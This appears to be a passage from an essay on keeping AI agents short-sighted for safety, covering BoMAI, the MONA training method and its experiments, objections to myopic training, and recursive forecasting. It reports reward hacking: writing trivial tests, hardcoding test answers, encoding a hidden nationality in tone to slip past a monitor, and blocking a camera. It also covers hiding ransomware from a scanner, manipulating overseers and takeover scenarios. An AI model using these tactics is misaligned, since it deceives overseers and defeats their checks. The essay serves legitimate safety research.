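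They would then need to record when each failure happened and what kind it was. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) borrows a suitable method from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. For each step, it estimates the chance that an agent fails there, given that it hasn't failed already. If that chance stays flat, a longer task only adds opportunities to fail. If it rises, something about running for longer is changing the agent. Honest mistakes, forgotten rules and deliberate violations would each need a separate count, because their rates could easily change in different directions.

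Even this would vary only the length of the work. To test the planning horizon, researchers could keep the job the same and change when the agent's reward is final. One group of agents would learn that their score was settled at the end of the job, and another that it also depended on the next ten jobs. Each agent would have a chance to keep a password that was useless for the current job but valuable later. If only the agents with later rewards kept it, the horizon would be the likely cause. If stronger models kept it in both groups, that would suggest a habit of collecting access or, as with the sabotage that MacDiarmid and colleagues saw, goals beyond the episode. Stronger models might also behave well because they recognized the test.

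Current evidence can't show whether failures grow with task length or with capability. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on a long task, its skill, its persistence, the length of the task and the lack of an honest solution may all contribute, and nobody has varied them one at a time. METR thinks limited capability does more than good alignment to stop current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control. Experiments on these models can show whether rule-breaking becomes more common, but they can't test directly whether a much stronger model that cared only about the next hour would use that hour to seize control.

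## Can an AI be kept short-sighted and still be useful?

Developers may have to decide how to train much stronger AI systems before anyone can test whether a short horizon makes such systems safe. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep an agent short-sighted however strong it becomes. But training on short episodes may not give an agent short-term goals, and an agent that does care only about the next hour may be little help with work that takes a year.

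### A room with one door

The strictest design is BoMAI, the boxed myopic agent that Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and no connection to the outside world. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

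BoMAI chooses actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then its rewards for that episode are final, so taking over the world wouldn't increase them. In the earlier model, this means the room keeps the time needed to seize control (k) above the time left (T) for any plan that requires affecting the outside world, however strong the agent is.

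The agent learns by comparing a huge number of hypotheses about how the world works, and plans with whichever is most probable. When it expects to learn a lot, it lets a human mentor choose its actions for an episode. It does this less and less often, and Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that in the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, but this is speculation.

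The safety proof has to close a loophole created by storing the rewards in the computer's memory. The agent might hypothesize that its reward is the stored number rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the stored number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the agent's observations, as the clean-water and keypress hypotheses did in the waterworks example.

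The remedy is to favour hypotheses that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A hypothesis that needs ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to

β^ℓ,

where β is a number between 0 and 1. Keeping track of the room should take less memory than keeping track of the room and the outside world. If the second takes ten more cells, its weight is about 1,000 times smaller at β = 0.5 and ten billion times smaller at β = 0.1. The theorem states that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards BoMAI always plans with a harmless hypothesis, one in which its actions can't affect its rewards by way of the outside world.

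The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Nobody tampers with the computer that runs the algorithm.
- The true description of the world is among the agent's hypotheses.
- Every harmful hypothesis that predicts accurately enough needs more memory than the true one.

The second assumption makes BoMAI impossible to build as specified, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. A follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), says the design isn't practical but predicts that it will matter once people can approximate general intelligence efficiently. The third assumption is plausible but unproven. The evidence for it is that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better programs on a public leaderboard.

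The theorem also gives no guarantee about the early episodes. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argue informally that the agent would learn that an open door ends its rewards long before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there. This argument is reasonable for an agent that starts out knowing nothing. But a language model has read about the outside world before it gets any reward, so it would have that knowledge before it learned that an open door ends its rewards.

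BoMAI limits the agent's goal horizon and what it can reach, but not how strongly it optimizes inside the room with the operator. The agent has a reason to give convincing answers, which need to be correct only where the operator would notice an error. It might also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter reply that the operator can defeat any such threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. But BoMAI is useless to an operator who never acts on its answers. They are more persuasive about ordinary bad advice, which people can often discover and correct. For example, a team could go back in and ask for the best argument that the next proposal will fail. This wouldn't help if the first proposal had already started an epidemic.

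### Reading the work

A company that wants an AI to send emails and run code on the internet can't keep it in a sealed room. *Process-based feedback* is a looser alternative. People judge each step by inspecting it and the AI's reasons for it, instead of waiting for the results. For the AI that writes software for a business, this means reading the code instead of running it. The AI then gains nothing by tampering with the results, and nobody later lowers its scores, which removes that source of pressure towards longer-term goals.

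Keeping an AI short-sighted means that reviewers judge its work without the information that results contain. They need that information more as the AI becomes better than they are. A sales email, for example, may be hard to judge before the customer answers, or a speech before an audience hears it.

Process-based feedback alone doesn't make an agent myopic, because training may still add up the scores for all the steps. Suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Reviewers score the tests by reading them, and the program by how many of the tests it passes.

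| What the AI does first | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Writes very easy tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The reviewers correctly prefer the thorough tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning still favours easy tests, because they raise the later score by more than they lower the first score.

### Optimizing one step at a time

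Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method that removes this advantage. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at step i that maximizes

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the episode, while MONA trains it to maximize

rᵢ + Aᵢ.

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward, and Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The method sets γ to 0 and gets its foresight from the overseer. In the table above, a MONA agent compares only 0.9 with 0.8, so it writes the thorough tests.

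MONA is designed to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which two or more steps together earn a high return that none could earn alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current situation, reward and approval, but not any later ones. It therefore has no incentive to prepare a trick for later, even if it knows one, though it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

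The overseer must not base approval on what happened after the action. Otherwise an action that made a later trick possible would earn approval because the trick worked, and the method would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Three tests

In the first of three experiments, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a simple programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but it wasn't told to score how much they covered. The researchers trained ten versions of Gemini with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same scores.

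Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that all had the same correct output, so that a trivial program could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The models trained with MONA had lower measured rewards but wrote better programs. A company choosing between the two methods by measured reward would therefore have picked the one that produced worse programs.

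In an interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, Filan (2025) asked why a MONA agent wouldn't also write easy tests. If reviewers care only about correctness, an easy test scores as well as a thorough one and takes less work. Lindner answered that the scoring model probably also scored thorough tests somewhat higher, and that the team hadn't tried scoring on correctness alone. He thinks this preference makes the experiment more realistic, since a human reviewer would also find ten nearly identical tests odd. So the overseer must rate the first step of the trick at least slightly below honest work, but doesn't have to recognize the trick.

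The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

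With ordinary training, the model made better decisions than was possible without the nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary was favourable. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary became a warning that she had very little disposable income. The MONA versions did about as well as is possible without the nationality, and changing it didn't affect their decisions.

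The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The experiment shows that ordinary training can teach a model to pass hidden information from one step to the next, but it doesn't show that the model did so to evade the monitor.

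The third experiment tested longer plans in a simple grid. An agent earned 1 for each block it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step, so a second block was worth up to 100 extra steps. A camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in, but the agent could push one block in front of the camera and then get both into the hole. Agents that optimized over a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, while the fully myopic agent pushed in one block as intended.

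Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon in the grid and added random errors to the overseer's estimates. With accurate estimates, one step of optimization was enough to do the task. With poor estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, though, some horizons were long enough for the task but too short for the trick. A developer would have to find such a horizon without knowing what the trick was.

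Farquhar and colleagues published the work in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They released the code for the grid, so other researchers can easily repeat and extend that part. The language-model results are harder to generalize, since both come from a single model on two-step tasks.

### What MONA gives up

MONA limits optimization strength as well as the horizon. The first section's agent, which planned ten choices together, could exert 20 bits of optimization. A MONA agent makes the same ten choices separately, at two bits each, and the overseer's judgement determines how well they fit together. The agent can't learn from experience that a strange-looking sequence works unusually well.

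Some of the plans this rules out are harmless and excellent. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts but was brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move would probably have discouraged it. A MONA agent can still outperform people, because recognizing a good step is often easier than thinking of one. Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless advise against using MONA for most current systems, whose mistakes people can still detect and correct.

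"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" recommends MONA when a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures. Suppose an AI told to make money discovers that it can send ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, and the developers use the scanner's alerts as a penalty in training. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent wouldn't learn this, because compressing the code earns no extra approval from an overseer who sees no point in it.

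MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, some models wrote code that checked for each test's input and returned the expected answer, which the researchers discouraged with a penalty for long programs. Lindner thinks such tricks are easier to detect because an agent has fewer ways to mislead people in one step than in ten. But a step lasts until the agent gets a reward or a response from its environment, so it can be as large as a whole program or a long message. Developers have to make each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. Farquhar and colleagues write that this could severely limit a strongly superhuman agent, but they don't know by how much. MONA would therefore keep a much stronger optimizer both safe and useful only if the optimizer could do useful work in steps that small.

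### Does approval bring the danger back?

In 2020, Richard Ngo argued that myopic training has serious drawbacks and no clear safety benefit. He first objects that an overseer who can't wait for results has to predict them, and so has to understand every method the agent is supposed to learn. AlphaGo could be trained with only a rule for deciding who had won, whereas training it on approval would have required someone who knew the value of each move. Ngo thinks this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

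His second objection is mathematical. Let M be the overseer's approval for a step. For any way of giving approval, a far-sighted agent would behave the same if its reward for each step were

M(this step) − γ × M(best next step).

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, the overseer's approval for this step is 9, and the best next step would get 10. The far-sighted agent's reward now is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, but it also expects future rewards worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 if it continues well. The step is worth 9 to it in total, the same as the approval the myopic agent receives. If approval accurately reflects long-term value, the same reasoning about the distant future helps both agents do well. Myopic training can therefore produce an AI that thinks about the future, and several of the method's defenders agree.

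The equivalence assumes that the agent can't influence its training. Ngo grants that a far-sighted agent has more reason to tamper with its rewards, but he doubts that an agent would discover tampering by accident. An agent that tampered on purpose would already have dangerous intentions, and myopic training might not have prevented them.

His third objection, which Filan put to Lindner, concerns an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To decide how good the first paragraph is, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. Suppose the AI plans to fill the book with propaganda for AI. If the overseer imagines the book in enough detail, the propaganda may work on them, and they will reward the paragraph that leads to it. If they imagine it only vaguely, they may be unable to reward good but complicated plans. An overseer who wants a rocket, for example, has to know months ahead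 which bolts it will need.

One reply is that errors in approval tend to be less dangerous than errors in reward. In a boat-racing game, an AI earned more points by driving in circles than by finishing the race. A person judging each steering move would soon have stopped approving. Someone who rewards an AI for getting more berries may not notice that the reward favours taking over every farm, but would notice a step towards doing so. A dangerous plan can succeed only if the overseer approves many separate steps. Ngo answers that these judgements aren't independent, because the overseer judges each step by whether it leads to the same goal. Ngo also argues that an equally watchful person could penalize the bad steps in ordinary training.

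Another reply is to score an AI by how closely it copies what a trusted overseer would do, rather than by what its actions would achieve. Manipulating the overseer then doesn't raise the AI's score unless the overseer would have done the same. The overseer could be a person helped by many AI assistants, and so be more capable than the AI in training. Ngo accepts that his point about manipulation doesn't apply to copying, but doubts that copying could compete with other methods. Some critics also suspect that a good enough copy of a powerful far-sighted planner would be about as dangerous as the planner.

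MONA's experiments support parts of both positions. Far-sighted training led to much worse cheating than myopic training, even though both used the same scores, so myopic training can help when the overseer is imperfect. Ngo's equivalence doesn't rule this out, because it compares perfect versions of the two methods. But in a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished each task, and the score for the resulting decision served as the approval. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the decisions again depended on nationality. This resembles the overseer who imagines the novel too vividly. A prediction market could fail in the same way, since traders who noticed the hidden information would correctly forecast a high reward.

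MONA works best when the overseer understands enough to see why a step is useful, but doesn't simply predict what will score well. Lindner expects most harmful plans to look worse than honest ones at first, though he accepts that a superhuman AI could find ways to make a bad plan look good. A much stronger optimizer would be better at finding such ways, and MONA rewards it for any that fit into one step.

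### Research in small pieces

How much these restrictions matter depends on what people need the AI to do. Carlsmith thinks a lot of AI safety research doesn't need an AI with long-term goals. An AI can look for bugs, attack a system to test its security, or run a brief experiment and write it up, all under fairly close supervision. Its supervisors can consider the long-term consequences themselves.

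He also thinks short-sighted AI can help with long projects that people couldn't plan alone. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but don't know how. An AI proposes one step at a time and cares only about the reward you give it for that proposal. If you can recognize good steps, its best strategy is to suggest steps that lead to the money, even though it gets its reward long before you make the money.

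The example assumes that the AI can't seize control of its reward, so it doesn't address the worry about a much stronger optimizer. It also assumes that you can recognize a good step. If you can't, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but fail, rather than plans that lead to an AI takeover. That is less frightening, but it is the same problem as Potemkin work. A reported bug is easy to check, but a claim that a new AI system has no hidden goals may be nearly impossible to check, and Carlsmith accepts that some of the most important safety tasks could be that hard to check.

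### Chaining short forecasts

Safety researchers may also want answers to questions that nobody can check for months, such as which safeguards will still work next year. Suppose developers rewarded an AI for accuracy only on forecasts that could be checked within a month, and scored its longer forecasts immediately by how good the reasoning looked. The AI may be able to predict an election three months away, but it would have no reason to try, because it would score best by making its reasoning look impressive.

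Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, describes a way around this that came mostly from Mallen and appeared in April 2026. For an election on 7 November, the developers would proceed as follows:

- On 7 August, they ask the AI what it will say on 7 September that it will say on 7 October about the election.
- On 7 September, they ask what it will say on 7 October, and use the answer to score the August forecast.
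- On 7 October, they ask who will win, and use the answer to score the September forecast.
- On 7 November, they score the October forecast by the actual result.

Each forecast is rewarded within a month, so an AI that looks only a month ahead has a reason to get it right. If the AI in August expects its September self to make a mistake, it should also expect that self to notice and avoid it, because the September forecast will be scored too. The best strategy throughout is to predict the real result. Without that result at the end, the forecasts could all agree and still be wrong.

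A shared bias can accumulate along the chain. If every forecast is two percentage points too optimistic about the next, the first forecast in a chain of twelve is 24 points too high. Some scoring rules make the bias grow exponentially. Training should reduce this bias, because each forecast misses the next by a visible two points. Arun's article is a proposal and gives no experimental results.

The method takes an AI that is already short-sighted and wants reward, and makes it more useful. It doesn't shorten the AI's horizon or reduce its strength. The AI has to believe that the developers will carry out the scoring, and the developers have to control the rewards until the last step. They therefore can't rely on it to forecast an AI takeover, because it might give whatever answer the winners would reward. A forecast that AI companies were about to speed up could also be self-fulfilling, like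 a forecast of a bank failure, if each company sped up in response. Arun also warns against training other AIs to produce good forecasts from such a system, because they could learn to tamper with whatever measurement settles the result.

### Who would buy it?

Many customers will want an AI that pursues a long project without asking them to approve each step. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to train AI to maximize, say, a company's profit over a year. Short-sighted systems could do some of this work in pieces, but people would have to check the pieces and fit them together, and a rival with a far-sighted agent could save that time. Companies are already building such agents, including OpenAI's model for very long runs.

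Even safety training involves the distant future. Developers want a model to refuse to help with a bomb whether the bomb would go off tomorrow or in ten years, and Carlsmith takes this as a sign that they don't want complete myopia. But they may not need to give the model a long-term goal, since a model that follows a rule against helping with bombs would refuse in both cases.

A ban on long-term planning agents, like the one Cohen, Kolt and Bengio proposed, would remove some of the commercial pressure if governments could enforce it. But Carlsmith agrees with critics that people could fairly easily turn a powerful short-sighted system into a dangerous long-term one. A customer could write a short program that repeatedly prompts the AI for the next step towards a ten-year goal and carries out every answer. The AI would still optimize only its immediate score, but nobody would check whether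 the steps were safe.
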